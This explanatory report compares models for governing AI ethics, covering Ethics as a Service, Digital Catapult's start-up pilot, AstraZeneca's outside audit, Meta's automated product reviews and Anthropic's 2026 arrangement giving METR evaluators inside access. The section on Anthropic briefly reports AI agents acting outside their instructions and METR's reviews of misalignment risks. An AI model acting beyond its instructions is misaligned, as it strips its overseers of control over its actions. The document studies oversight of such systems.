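| Defining each principle in context | Staff | Staff, using the board's procedure | Third party |
| Evaluating the available tools | Staff | Board, which approves a list | Third party |
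| Choosing tools | Staff | Staff, from the approved list | Third party |
| Using the tools | Staff | Staff | Staff |
| Reviewing the system at three stages | Staff | Staff | Third party |
| Auditing | Staff | Board | Third party |
| Deciding to stop a harmful system | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |

Under Ethics as a Service, staff must also publicly document how they followed the procedure, including who made each decision, when and why. The board writes the code through discussion with people the company's systems might affect, and those people are supposed to have a real influence on the design. The board audits the conduct of the whole company as well as the finished product.

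The board is independent in that the company does not employ its members, but they work closely enough with the company to see its documents, data and code, if necessary under a non-disclosure agreement. That would give the board much of an internal auditor's access without an employee's conflict of interest. But only the staff have a duty to publish. Morley and colleagues do not say that the board must publish its audits, and a non-disclosure agreement could prevent it.

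### One hiring tool under each model

Suppose a company builds a tool that shortlists job applicants and tests it on 400 men and 200 women. By the company's own measure, 160 of the men and 60 of the women are qualified. The tool shortlists 80 of the qualified men, 30 of the qualified women and nobody else. That is half the qualified applicants of each sex, which satisfies one common definition of fairness. But it is also 20% of all the men and only 15% of all the women, so the tool fails another definition, which requires equal selection rates. Digital Catapult's *Lessons in practical AI ethics* (2020) counts more than 21 mathematical approaches to fairness, so a company can look for one that gives the answer it wants.

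When a company handles ethics in-house, its developers write a code of ethics that promises fairness, run both tests, and decide that fairness means finding the same share of the qualified applicants in each group. They may be right, but they decided after seeing the results, their colleagues do the audit, and the company doesn't have to tell outsiders that the tool failed the other test. Nobody outside the company asks how it measured qualification, either. If it relied on the ratings of managers who undervalued women, the tool will reproduce their bias and still pass the company's test.

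With outside responsibility, a third party requires equal selection rates and specifies the software for checking them. To comply without shortlisting fewer men, the company has to shortlist 40 women. If the company's measure of qualification was biased, this is probably an improvement, because the rule doesn't depend on that measure. If the measure was sound, and the extra women all come from the qualified group, a qualified woman now has a two in three chance of reaching the shortlist, while an equally qualified man has a one in two chance. The company cannot contest the requirement, and its staff just run the software, so they have little reason to consider whether the measure was biased.

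Under Ethics as a Service, the board talks to job applicants, employers and others before it writes the code. Suppose it then approves both fairness tests and a checklist for examining how a company measures qualification. It also sets out the steps for choosing among them. The staff pick the definition based on qualified applicants and publish their reasons. A rejected applicant or a journalist can read those reasons and dispute them, and the board later checks whether the staff followed the steps and whether the result is justifiable.

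The staff can still choose the test that makes their tool look better, since both tests are on the list. A board could make this harder by requiring them to choose before they see any results, although Morley and colleagues do not suggest this. The main advantage over in-house responsibility is that the choice is public. This meets half of the definition of accountability, since the staff must explain their decision to people who can question it, but it is much less clear whether anyone could then impose consequences.

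### Gaps in the proposal

Morley and colleagues treat in-house responsibility as too flexible and outside responsibility as too strict, but they link strictness to where decisions are made only by analogy with cloud computing. A software provider that serves thousands of customers limits their options because it runs the same product for all of them. A third party that writes an ethical code has no similar reason to make it rigid, and a company can impose a rigid code on itself.

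The strictness of Ethics as a Service depends largely on how many tools the board approves. If it approved only one tool and one definition of fairness, staff would have about as little freedom as under outside responsibility, whereas forty tools would give them nearly as much as they have in-house. The arrangement therefore isn't necessarily a compromise between strict and flexible governance. Morley and colleagues don't discuss how many tools the board should approve.

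They also compare very few arrangements. The three models differ on every task in the table except using the tools and deciding to stop a harmful system. Assigning each of the other seven tasks entirely to the company or entirely to an outside body gives 2⁷, or 128, possible arrangements. The argument about audits is a reason to find an auditor with both access and independence, but it does not show that the auditor should also write the code and approve the tools.

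There is a good reason to keep those jobs apart. If the staff follow the board's procedure faithfully and the hiring tool still treats people unfairly, an honest auditor would have to blame the procedure, and so the board. Morley and colleagues ask whether a board that audits would be tempted to exaggerate the success of its own work, but leave the question open. A separate auditor would not have that temptation and would be less likely to share the board's blind spots, but another group of people would have to be paid to learn how the company works. Morley and colleagues also ask whether paying board members would create a conflict of interest. Unpaid experts, however, may not have time to audit a whole company.

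Stopping a harmful system raises a similar problem. The board's procedure must include "mechanisms for closing down" a system that breaches the principles, but Morley and colleagues don't say who should use them and list that question among those for future pilots to answer. The decision is harder because they treat fairness as a matter of degree, like speed, so that one algorithm can be fairer than another but none is simply fair or unfair. A board would therefore have to decide how much fairness is enough before anyone could say that a system had breached that principle, much as traffic authorities set a speed limit.

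The board is also supposed to offer tools that have proved effective, but Morley and colleagues found little evidence that any existing tools have much effect. A board set up in 2021 would have had to approve tools based on their design or list almost none.

The proposal became more cautious before publication. The preprint says that distributing responsibility in this way "will" overcome many of the limitations of current approaches. The published article changes this to "may" and adds open questions about who audits, who is paid and who can stop a project. Both versions say that nobody yet knows whether the model works in practice. Both also disclose that three of the six authors worked for Digital Catapult, that Digital Catapult partly funded Morley's work, and that Floridi chaired its ethics board. Readers can judge the argument largely on its merits, but these ties matter for the evidence,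 because nearly all of it comes from the same group.

### What practitioners told the researchers

The model gives several tasks to "the AI practitioners", which assumes that a company's staff would know which of them should do what. Later in 2021, *Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021) reported a survey of 54 people about ethics in AI development, along with interviews with six practitioners. In the survey, 91% said it was very important to design AI products ethically, but respondents agreed much less about who should be responsible for this. Of the respondents, 24% thought that everyone involved in designing, developing or deploying a system should be responsible, and only 13% thought that the executive team should share the responsibility. Fewer than two thirds were confident that they knew whom to approach with an ethical concern.

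If everyone shares responsibility and no particular person is assigned it, a board that asks for an explanation may have trouble finding the person who should give it. Interviewees also warned that employees who take on responsibility without support from senior management risk retaliation and burnout. Companies outside the survey also find roles and responsibilities hard to define, according to Digital Catapult's *Challenges to Responsible AI Adoption in Industry* (2021), which came out of a working group of UK organisations that use or buy AI.

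Some answers support the idea of an approved list. While 28% of respondents said they would find ethical design specifications useful, only 13% had used any. One interviewee said of doing the right thing that "we just don't know what that is or how to do it". Other answers give less support to letting staff define the principles. Asked which principles their companies claimed to follow, respondents most often named privacy and security (41%), which data protection law already covers, and least often autonomy and solidarity (7%). Left to themselves, such companies might define ethics as little more than legal compliance. Several interviewees said they would prefer enforceable standards, as long as they were practical, which suggests that some practitioners want less discretion than Ethics as a Service would give them.

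These figures are rough. The 13% who named executives were seven people, and the 6% who had used outside ethical audits were three. Even a random sample of 54 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either side of the 24% figure, and this sample was recruited through social media and mailing lists, which probably attracted people who already cared about ethics. The breakdown by type of organisation covers only 40 of the 54 respondents, and all the interviewees were in the UK. Morley and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have misunderstood the questions and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and they advise treating the results as those of a pilot study.

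### The Digital Catapult pilot

Digital Catapult had already been trying out parts of the model. It launched its ethics committee in July 2018, with Floridi as chair, to help put theories of responsible AI into practice, according to Digital Catapult (2018). Computer Weekly quoted Digital Catapult's chief executive, Jeremy Silver, as saying that enforceable rules might deter companies from exploring responsible AI at such an early stage. The committee worked with start-ups in Machine Intelligence Garage, a programme that gave young machine-learning companies computing power and business support. Each start-up had a consultation with two committee members, based on the ethics framework. By April 2020 more than 35 had taken part, and a few had gone on to a "deep dive", in which committee members advised a company for about a year.

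The consultations gave start-ups a second opinion they might not have sought. In one case, employees at a manufacturing site received a notification and a consent request whenever a manager added them to an application. Digital Catapult pointed out that workers may not feel able to refuse. Many start-ups also equated responsible use of data with obeying the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the advisers had to keep raising the questions the law leaves open.

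The pilot left out the parts of Ethics as a Service that would restrain an unwilling company. The committee advised start-ups but did not rule on whether they were ethical, and Digital Catapult told them that the consultations were not a way to judge them or remove them from the programme. It defended this by arguing that people talk more openly when no ruling depends on what they say. Dessein's point that a veto can make subordinates less candid partly supports this. However, a start-up could hear the advice and change nothing. Some start-ups had decided against projects they considered unfair, but Digital Catapult does not attribute those decisions to the committee.

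The start-ups wanted more structure. They asked for clearer guidance on who should be responsible for each issue, since the person who checks data for bias is rarely the one who hires staff. They also asked repeatedly for a checklist, but Digital Catapult refused because it did not want companies to do the minimum needed for a stamp of approval. That worry is reasonable, but a ten-person company with no ethicist may get more from an imperfect checklist than from a long list of open questions.

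Digital Catapult's *Unveiling the commercial value of the responsible use of AI* (2021) describes one deep dive. Loomi, a start-up with about ten staff, was building a virtual assistant to sort people's email and news. Its adviser drew up recommendations for the next month, quarter and year, such as explaining the use of data in plain language, documenting data sets, and holding an ethics review every six months. Loomi had trained its prototype on the emails of about 150 people at Enron, the collapsed energy company. When the team examined this data more closely, they found it full of financial and corporate jargon and realised they needed more informal and personal writing. They also added a button that shows users why they are seeing an item.

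Loomi reported that its model's accuracy rose from 60–70% to 98% and that more visitors to its website became customers, and it rated the programme ten out of ten. This is weak evidence for the programme, and even weaker for Ethics as a Service. Nobody compared Loomi with a start-up that had no advice, and a young company's product often improves over a year anyway. Accuracy and sales also mostly measure commercial success. The closer look at the Enron data is better evidence, because it connects a recommendation to something the team then discovered. But Digital Catapult treated its milestones as recommendations, acknowledged that Loomi might still be exploring some of them, and described no audit of whether Loomi had followed them.

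Digital Catapult later lost confidence in the consultations. Its case study for a UK government portfolio, *Ethics upskilling and tool development for startups*, concluded that without longer support they "only create limited change". The advisers had spent most of each session learning what the start-up did, and then identified problems without showing how to solve them. *From principles to practice*, which launched the portfolio for the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in June 2023, cautions that including a case study does not mean endorsing it. But the criticism is more credible because it concerns Digital Catapult's own earlier method.

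The replacement was a programme of workshops, peer mentoring and self-assessment. Start-ups draw up their own ethics roadmap and complete a questionnaire that generates a label showing the state of their data ethics. Digital Catapult admits this works only if participants take the tools seriously. The new programme is closer to in-house responsibility than to Ethics as a Service, because the companies assess themselves and the case study mentions no outside check on their answers. A start-up could show customers its label without changing anything, although Digital Catapult had once said it did not want to brand companies as ethical.

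The pilot never included a board with the power to audit, so its disappointing consultations are not evidence against one. A brief search for published tests of the complete model found none. *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* (2023) argues that AI governance needs the model, but restates the proposal without adding evidence. To test the model properly, researchers would have to compare companies that received only advice with companies that agreed to let a board audit them and publish the results, though the companies most likely to agree are probably those that least need a board.

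## AstraZeneca: common principles, separate business areas and an outside audit

The start-ups in Digital Catapult's pilot received advice, but nobody audited whether they followed it. AstraZeneca, a drug company based in Cambridge, England, hired an outside firm in 2021 to check whether its staff were following its ethical principles. With more than 76,000 employees, it also had to decide how much freedom to give the different parts of the company, a question that a ten-person start-up does not face.

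### One set of principles, applied separately

AstraZeneca's board published its Principles for Ethical Data and AI in November 2020. They commit the company to uses of data and AI that are private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". The company's sustainability team led the early drafting with help from consultants, according to Gartner's *Driving Growth Through Innovation*.

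The company's business areas already ran largely independently of one another. As Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, explain, AstraZeneca let each area build its own governance to suit its aims, its experience with digital technology and its ways of working, as long as the result was consistent with the principles. Four company-wide measures supported the business areas:

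- A compliance document put each principle in more concrete terms. Under fairness, for example, staff were to "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets".
- An online playbook gave guidance on developing, testing and using AI systems, and summarised the regulations for different uses.
- An AI resolution board reviewed high-risk uses, while an internal advisory service offered ethical guidance and monitored how teams governed their projects.
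- An outside firm audited the arrangement at the end of 2021.

Even the compliance document leaves room for judgement. A team training software to read medical scans, for example, still has to decide which patients a data set must include to count as inclusive. The economic models discussed earlier give some support to leaving such choices to the business areas, since the areas belong to one company and share its mission. But the public sees a single AstraZeneca, so a scandal over a sales tool could also damage trust in the company's clinical trials. This gave head office a reason to care how each area used its freedom.

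### The study and the audit

Jakob Mökander, then a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, observed the company for 12 months. His supervisor and co-author was Luciano Floridi, who had also co-written the Ethics as a Service proposal. Mökander joined weekly online meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, some of them more than once. He took notes instead of recording, to put people at ease.

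AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, although the university administered the money. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) adds that the company had a public relations interest in the research, and that staff often asked him how to handle problems he was supposed to be observing. He pointed them to sources but did not give his own opinion. These ties are a reason for caution about his more favourable judgements, but they cast less doubt on the problems he reports, which the company had no obvious interest in publicising.

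Mökander and Floridi call an audit ethics-based when the norms that auditors check against are moral principles. AstraZeneca's auditors came from a large professional services firm, which the researchers agreed not to name. The auditors examined the company's overall governance and then looked in depth at selected projects. They interviewed staff and read documents, but did not test any AI system or review its code, data or outputs.

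The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair, rather than using yes-or-no checklists. One auditor told the researchers that follow-up questions produced the richest information. An employee said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?", objecting that they were only discussing basic assumptions and whether the documentation was complete.

Mökander and Floridi defend auditing processes on the grounds that it requires less access to trade secrets and can improve a company's future systems as well as judge its existing ones. They concede that such an audit cannot verify what effects a system that keeps learning will have over time. But it cannot verify a system's present effects either. An auditor who never sees the outputs can confirm that the team had a sensible plan for avoiding bias, but not that the system works equally well for men and women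 today.

Because they knew the audit was coming, managers talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas set up governance that they could show the auditors. One interviewee had to remind colleagues that the point was "to do the right thing" and not to prepare for an audit. But the principles spread slowly. The company spent more than six months writing them and another year embedding them, and during the audit some parts of the organisation had still not heard of the compliance document.

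### What counts as AI

AstraZeneca also had to decide which systems the principles covered. Its internal auditors wanted a broad definition of AI so that risks would not go unnoticed, but some managers and statisticians feared this would add bureaucracy to well-established methods. One manager insisted that the team had no AI projects, only large-scale analytics using standard statistical techniques. In a companion paper, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022), three of whom were AstraZeneca employees, recall "countless meetings" about what should count as AI.

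In the end the company listed examples instead of relying on a precise definition. A t-test, a routine check of whether the difference between two averages could be due to chance, is exempt when a researcher runs it as part of data analysis. But the rules cover an automated statistical test that informs decisions about people, such as which patients go into which arm of a clinical trial. Coverage depends on what a calculation is for, not how sophisticated it is, which seems right given the harm a simple kidney formula could do. The company then classed each covered system as low, medium or high risk, based on the harm it could do to people or the company and how far it made decisions without human judgement.

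A list of examples helps a manager decide about one system, but it does not show how many systems the company has. AstraZeneca had no complete inventory of its systems, so the auditors relied on the business to identify and select the projects they examined in depth.

This was probably the audit's most serious weakness. Suppose a company has 100 AI systems and 20 of them have serious problems. Auditors who pick ten at random from a full list have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the 20. If managers instead put forward the ten projects they are proudest of, the chance could be close to zero. Mökander and Floridi do not suggest that anyone at AstraZeneca hid projects, but projects could be missed without anyone hiding them, because a manager who sincerely believes that a team does no AI would put nothing forward.

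### Differences between R&D and Commercial

The business areas also differed in what they thought they were guarding against. R&D builds many of its own AI systems to discover and test drugs, so understanding the statistics is part of its core work, and a central office manages its data. In Commercial, sales representatives mostly use analytics software as a means to an end, and the area relies more on outside partners who know the local markets.

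Many people in R&D worked with patients or their data and tended to think of risks to patients. Some who had spent years on data protection thought "AI ethics" meant only privacy. People in Commercial usually understood risk as financial or contractual. A company-wide instruction to govern high-risk systems more tightly could therefore lead the two areas to worry about different systems.

The auditors could ask how AstraZeneca's own teams had collected and cleaned their data, but neither the auditors nor the company could fully see how outside suppliers had trained the systems they sold. One employee said they had tried and failed to get access to a system's training data, and that the auditors would have to ask the external partner.

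Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company applies its standards only to the systems it builds itself, its teams may outsource the risky projects. They compare this to ethics dumping. Their solution is to add ethical criteria to the company's existing procurement checks and to its contracts with research partners. AstraZeneca is probably large enough to insist on such terms with a start-up, but a small hospital buying from a large software company would find it much harder.

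### The same questions with different answers

Mökander and Floridi distinguish two kinds of checking to deal with the differences between business areas. Compliance assurance means comparing a system with existing laws and regulations, and risk assurance means asking open-ended questions about how the system works. They recommend making compliance checks uniform across a company and adapting risk checks to how each business area understands risk.

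In the companion paper, published later the same year, Mökander and colleagues recommend something that sounds like the reverse. They argue that a multinational cannot always audit all its parts for compliance with the same standards, because laws vary between countries and industries. But they say it can and should put every part through the same risk audit, because managers in each area would have room to justify their own choices. Mökander's thesis repeats the earlier paper's advice.

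The two recommendations about risk are compatible if every business area answers the same questions in its own way. AstraZeneca's audit worked roughly like this, with the same objective in every area but different methods of verification. For example, head office might ask each area which of its systems could harm people, who watches for that harm, and what happens when they find it. R&D could describe how it tests scan-reading software on different groups of patients, and Commercial could point to a contract that lets it inspect a supplier's data. As in management-based regulation, each area would be strictly required to answer but would have flexibility over the content of its answer.

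The advice on compliance is harder to reconcile, but a company can avoid part of the problem by having auditors check every business area against its own compliance document, which stays the same even where the laws differ.

Asking every business area the same questions does not ensure good answers. Mökander and Floridi call the patient-centred and financial views of risk equally valid, which is too generous if it means that either is sufficient on its own. A sales team could explain thoroughly how it manages contractual risk without ever considering whether its software steers doctors towards a drug unsuitable for some of their patients. AstraZeneca's risk levels take account of harm to people, so head office would have grounds to reject such an answer. But someone there must be responsible for judging answers and know enough about the business area to do it well.

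### Accountability or only explanations

The audit was meant for decision-makers inside the company, where senior managers can normally cut a project's budget or end it in response to a bad answer. Digital Catapult's advisers could not do this. The AI resolution board may have had similar power over high-risk uses, although neither paper explains whether it could block one.

It is less clear whether anybody used this power. Neither paper mentions a project that AstraZeneca stopped because of the audit. Mökander and Floridi set out to describe the difficulties of auditing and did not measure its effect on the company's AI systems. Their best evidence of a change in practice is an employee's comment that working with the AI ethics and governance team had given "new points to consider" when developing a system.

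People outside the company gained much less. Patients and regulators cannot learn from the two papers what the auditors concluded about any particular project, or check whether AstraZeneca acted on those conclusions. The company also chose and paid the auditors, and it wrote the principles they applied. Under Ethics as a Service, an independent board would write those principles. The arrangement therefore offered some accountability to AstraZeneca's leaders, but patients had to trust the company's account of the results.

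### What it cost

About four full-time staff coordinated the company's AI governance during 2020 and 2021. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of employees' time, equivalent to three or four people working on it full-time. This is small for a company of AstraZeneca's size, about a minute and a half per employee. The figure leaves out the auditors' fee, the time senior staff spent drafting the principles, and the cost of carrying out the auditors' recommendations. Technical tests would have added more.

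For comparison, Mökander and Floridi cite the European Commission's estimate that certifying one AI system under the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, would cost €16,800–23,000, or 10–14% of the cost of developing it. Critics thought this was too low. If a company has hundreds of systems, a single audit of its processes can look cheap compared with certifying them all, but it reveals less about each one.

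Both papers argue that companies have clear incentives to pay for such governance, mainly because problems are cheaper to fix early. Mökander and Floridi mention that a software bug can cost up to 15 times as much to fix in testing as in the design phase. This is weak support, because a company wants to fix its bugs anyway, while a system that treats some patients unfairly may cost it nothing for years.

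The papers also present AstraZeneca as highly representative of large firms that have adopted AI principles, but the companion paper gives reasons to doubt this. It calls drug companies well placed to lead on AI governance because they have long handled sensitive data and already have structures for managing the risks of new technology. If AstraZeneca could not list its AI systems despite these advantages, firms in less regulated industries may well find it harder to list theirs.

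### Changes since the audit

AstraZeneca has since built up its central staff. By 2024 it had an Enterprise Data Office of more than 200 people, whose work included promoting responsible use of data and AI, according to DataIQ. It also has a global AI governance team, which covers the systems the company buys as well as those it develops, according to IAPP's profile of the team's head, *Oliver Patel, AIGP, CIPP/E*. R&D still has its own governance. An AstraZeneca job advertisement, WORK180's *Senior Director, AI Governance*, describes a post leading AI governance strategy with R&D's leaders, overseeing assessments and liaising with the central team.

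At the same time, the company has let employees make more of the first decisions themselves, while experts concentrate on high-risk uses. Brian Dummann, its chief data officer, described the change in CDO Magazine's *Inside AstraZeneca’s AI Strategy* (2025). Separate groups used to review privacy, security and AI governance, and he wanted a single assessment to cover several of these areas and show where a project needed further review. A team called the AI Accelerator brings together technology, legal, compliance and governance staff to approve new uses faster, aiming to take hours or days rather than the weeks or months older processes took.

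This depends on employees recognising a high-risk use. Dummann reported in CDO Magazine's *What's Next for Healthcare AI?* (2025) that more than 17,000 employees had earned a certificate in a voluntary AI training programme by November 2025. He thought that over a third of the workforce might have one by the end of the year, which would still leave most employees without one.

AI agents, which can take a series of actions without a person approving each step, have since put more strain on the rules. AstraZeneca had more than a dozen in use when Dummann gave the talk on which Domino, a software vendor, based its undated page *How AstraZeneca governs agentic AI at enterprise scale*. The company's earlier governance was designed for a person entering one request and getting one answer. After an internal AI audit with "eye-opening" results, possibly the 2021 audit, the company began building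 compliance into its software platforms so that it would not have to review each project separately. This includes a central gateway to more than 75 approved AI models.

The gateway resembles the approved list of tools in Ethics as a Service, except that the company runs it. It could also help with the missing inventory, because if the platform logs what every agent does, as Dummann recommends, auditors could use the logs to choose their own sample of the systems that run through it. But software that checks permissions cannot judge whether a use is fair to patients, and with fewer project reviews, people have fewer chances to consider that question.

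These accounts come from the company's own staff and from businesses with something to sell, and the interviewer for CDO Magazine worked in marketing at a data management firm. AstraZeneca's chief architect, Filin-Matthews, was more sceptical, predicting in CIJ Europe's *AstraZeneca’s Chief Architect on Scaling Enterprise AI* that in five years "we'll have learned a lot, failed in some areas" and still lack adequate governance and control of AI agents.

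## AI developers: in-house ethics teams and outside evaluators with inside access

AstraZeneca's audit covered AI that the company uses in its own business. Companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic build AI for other people to use, so a careless decision by one of their product teams can affect very many people outside the company. These developers have mostly handled ethics in-house, but in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let staff from outside organisations start working inside the two companies, with the right to publish at least some of what they find.

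### Ethics staff without authority

Many technology companies that published AI principles also hired people to apply them. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 of these people in the United States, including engineers, product managers and researchers. All were working on AI ethics at a technology company or had done so within the previous three years.

The interviewees were supposed to improve the company's products, but other teams owned those products and had their own features to finish and deadlines to meet. The ethics staff had little authority over those teams. They depended on personal relationships and support from senior managers, and found it hard to win arguments about harms that had not happened yet.

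In-house ethics teams did better when they could argue that a change would help the company comply with regulation or improve the product. Suppose a company sells software that scores video job interviews. Its ethics staff could probably get the product team to stop the software marking down applicants with certain accents, since this makes the scores less accurate and may be illegal. They would find it much harder to persuade the company not to score facial expressions at all, if doing so is legal and customers want it. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", which has little to offer on questions beyond compliance and quality.

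They explain the gap between principles and products as decoupling, an idea from the sociology of organisations. An organisation under outside pressure adopts a policy or creates a department, which satisfies its critics, while its everyday work carries on as before. This can happen without anyone lying, since even the employees of a large company may believe that the new department is changing the products. The ethics staff in the study tried to close this gap by adding steps to the release process, standardising documentation and building tools that other teams could reuse. They often got these practices adopted, but the practices frequently did not change what the company built.

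Earlier research that Ahlawat and colleagues review found similar problems. Ali and colleagues described ethics workers as "ethics entrepreneurs", who have to promote change without the power to require it. This can be risky, as Morley and colleagues' interviewees also warned, because a manager whose launch they delay may have influence over their careers. Other researchers observed staff "piggybacking", for example by adding a fairness checklist to a privacy review that product teams already had to pass. This gives the checklist the authority of the privacy review, but it can reduce fairness to another form to fill in. Another study found that developers sometimes alter a system to suit the measures in a fairness toolkit, even when those measures do not apply to it. A board that approves a list of tools, as in Ethics as a Service, would have to watch for this.

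Companies have managed privacy in-house for longer than AI ethics, through chief privacy officers, engineering teams and internal audits. The legal scholar Ari Waldman argued that these staff worked under such tight constraints that they served their companies' interest in collecting data. In his account, companies produced a lot of documents, but the emphasis on procedures instead of required results left people with weak protection. Management-based regulation could have the same weakness, because it also relies on procedures.

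Interviews with 26 people cannot show how common these problems are, and people who work on ethics may not notice when a product team avoids a harm without their help. The study also describes the industry before 2025. Since then, Meta has made plans to give its product teams more responsibility for judging risks, while Anthropic and OpenAI have brought in outsiders.

### Meta's product reviews

Meta used to have central reviewers with the authority that the ethics staff in the interviews lacked. They checked new features on Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook for risks such as breaches of privacy and harm to children. A product team could not release an update to billions of users until the reviewers approved it, as Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, for the US broadcaster NPR. Some of this authority came from outside the company, because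 an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required Meta to carry out privacy reviews, according to current and former employees. The commission, a US consumer protection agency, has supervised Meta's handling of personal data since 2012.

In the spring of 2025 Meta began to automate the reviews. A product team now fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies the project's risks and sets requirements. The team then confirms for itself that it has met them. Human review is no longer the default, though people still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or those on which the team wants more feedback. According to internal documents, Meta expected to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

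Meta's chief privacy officer for product, Michel Protti, told staff that the aim was to simplify decisions and empower product teams. The company said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated system's decisions. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would have to use more AI, because people can only do so much, but she wanted people to check the results. One good argument for automating low-risk decisions is that reviewers who no longer have to approve every change to a menu's layout have more time to examine a feature that lets strangers contact children.

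But the internal documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, which are not obviously low-risk areas. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

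AI models have improved a great deal since then, so an AI reviewer is now less likely to be too poor a judge. Krieger's point about incentives still applies. A team that wants to launch next week has a reason to describe its project as routine, and even an excellent model cannot assess a risk that the team leaves out of the questionnaire unless it can also examine the product. In Dessein's model, the case for delegation depends on the bias of the people given the decision being small, but Meta delegated decisions to people with a known bias.

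Auditing a random sample of the automated decisions may catch few serious problems if they are rare. Suppose Meta's teams propose 1,000 changes, 30 of which carry a serious risk. People review 100 of the changes, including 20 risky ones that the teams referred to them, and the AI system wrongly approves the other 10 risky changes. An audit of a random 5% of the 900 automated decisions would cover 45 changes and have only about a 40% chance of including at least one of those 10. Auditors would do better to concentrate on changes involving sensitive subjects, such as features for teenagers, regardless of the questionnaire answers.

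Allyn and Bond relied partly on anonymous employees, who may have been worried about their own jobs, and had no evidence that the new reviews produced worse decisions. Their most informative detail may be the exception for the EU, where the law requires large platforms to police harmful content more strictly. An internal announcement said that Meta's headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions about products and user data there. Meta therefore planned to keep more central oversight where regulators demanded more of it, which fits the finding that regulation is one of the few arguments a product team will listen to.

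### Independence and power

Meta's reviewers could block a product but worked for the company. The members of Google's 2019 advisory council were outsiders, but Google's teams could ignore their advice. A company that sets up an outside board has to decide who appoints the members, what they can see, and whether their decisions are binding. It also matters who can abolish the board, since even a veto would have given little security to Google's council, which the company dissolved after nine days.

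These choices affect one another. Members who meet four times a year and see only what managers show them would not know which projects to veto. They would know much more if they worked in the company every day, but they might then come to share its assumptions, particularly if it also paid them. The agreements of 2026 solve some of the problems with access and payment but hardly reduce the company's power over its own products.

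### Anthropic's agreement with METR

According to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (2026), a new case of AI agents acting outside their instructions came to light every week or two from late August 2026, and calls for independent checks on AI companies grew. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on other developers to do the same. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

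On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. METR would see the unpublished information and share evidence and conclusions with the public. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be experts who are independent of the company and own no shares in it.

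Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools, with roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Under the main terms, which Syzov quotes, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. METR publishes its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two organisations defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

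The METR team is much like the embedded board in Ethics as a Service, but it has a clearer right to publish and a narrower job. METR does not write Anthropic's principles or approve its tools, so it does not have to judge the results of its own advice.

The arrangement could improve matters for employees who lack authority. An Anthropic researcher who thinks managers have ignored a danger can now tell someone who is free to write about it. This should reduce the personal risk of speaking up, unless a report contains enough detail for managers to identify the source.

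### What the evaluators found

METR had already reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports before October. On 20 October it published another, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers had not yet received the new access and worked only from the company's internal version of a report from August. Under the older terms, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. They called the review relatively lightweight and expected different terms to govern future work.

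METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on much deeper access to examine how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

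METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main measurement, based on Anthropic's version of an AI capabilities index, was 1.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the result fell to 1.4. Two possible reasons are that the index had understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were and that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

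On the same day, METR published a companion review of Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold meant to give early warning of such risks. A company that decides alone whether its models have crossed its own threshold has an obvious interest in the answer, so a second opinion from people who have seen the internal data is useful.

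### Redacted evidence

The public could read METR's conclusions, but METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had described in October. Perhaps the two organisations had agreed the terms before then, since METR's work started in August.

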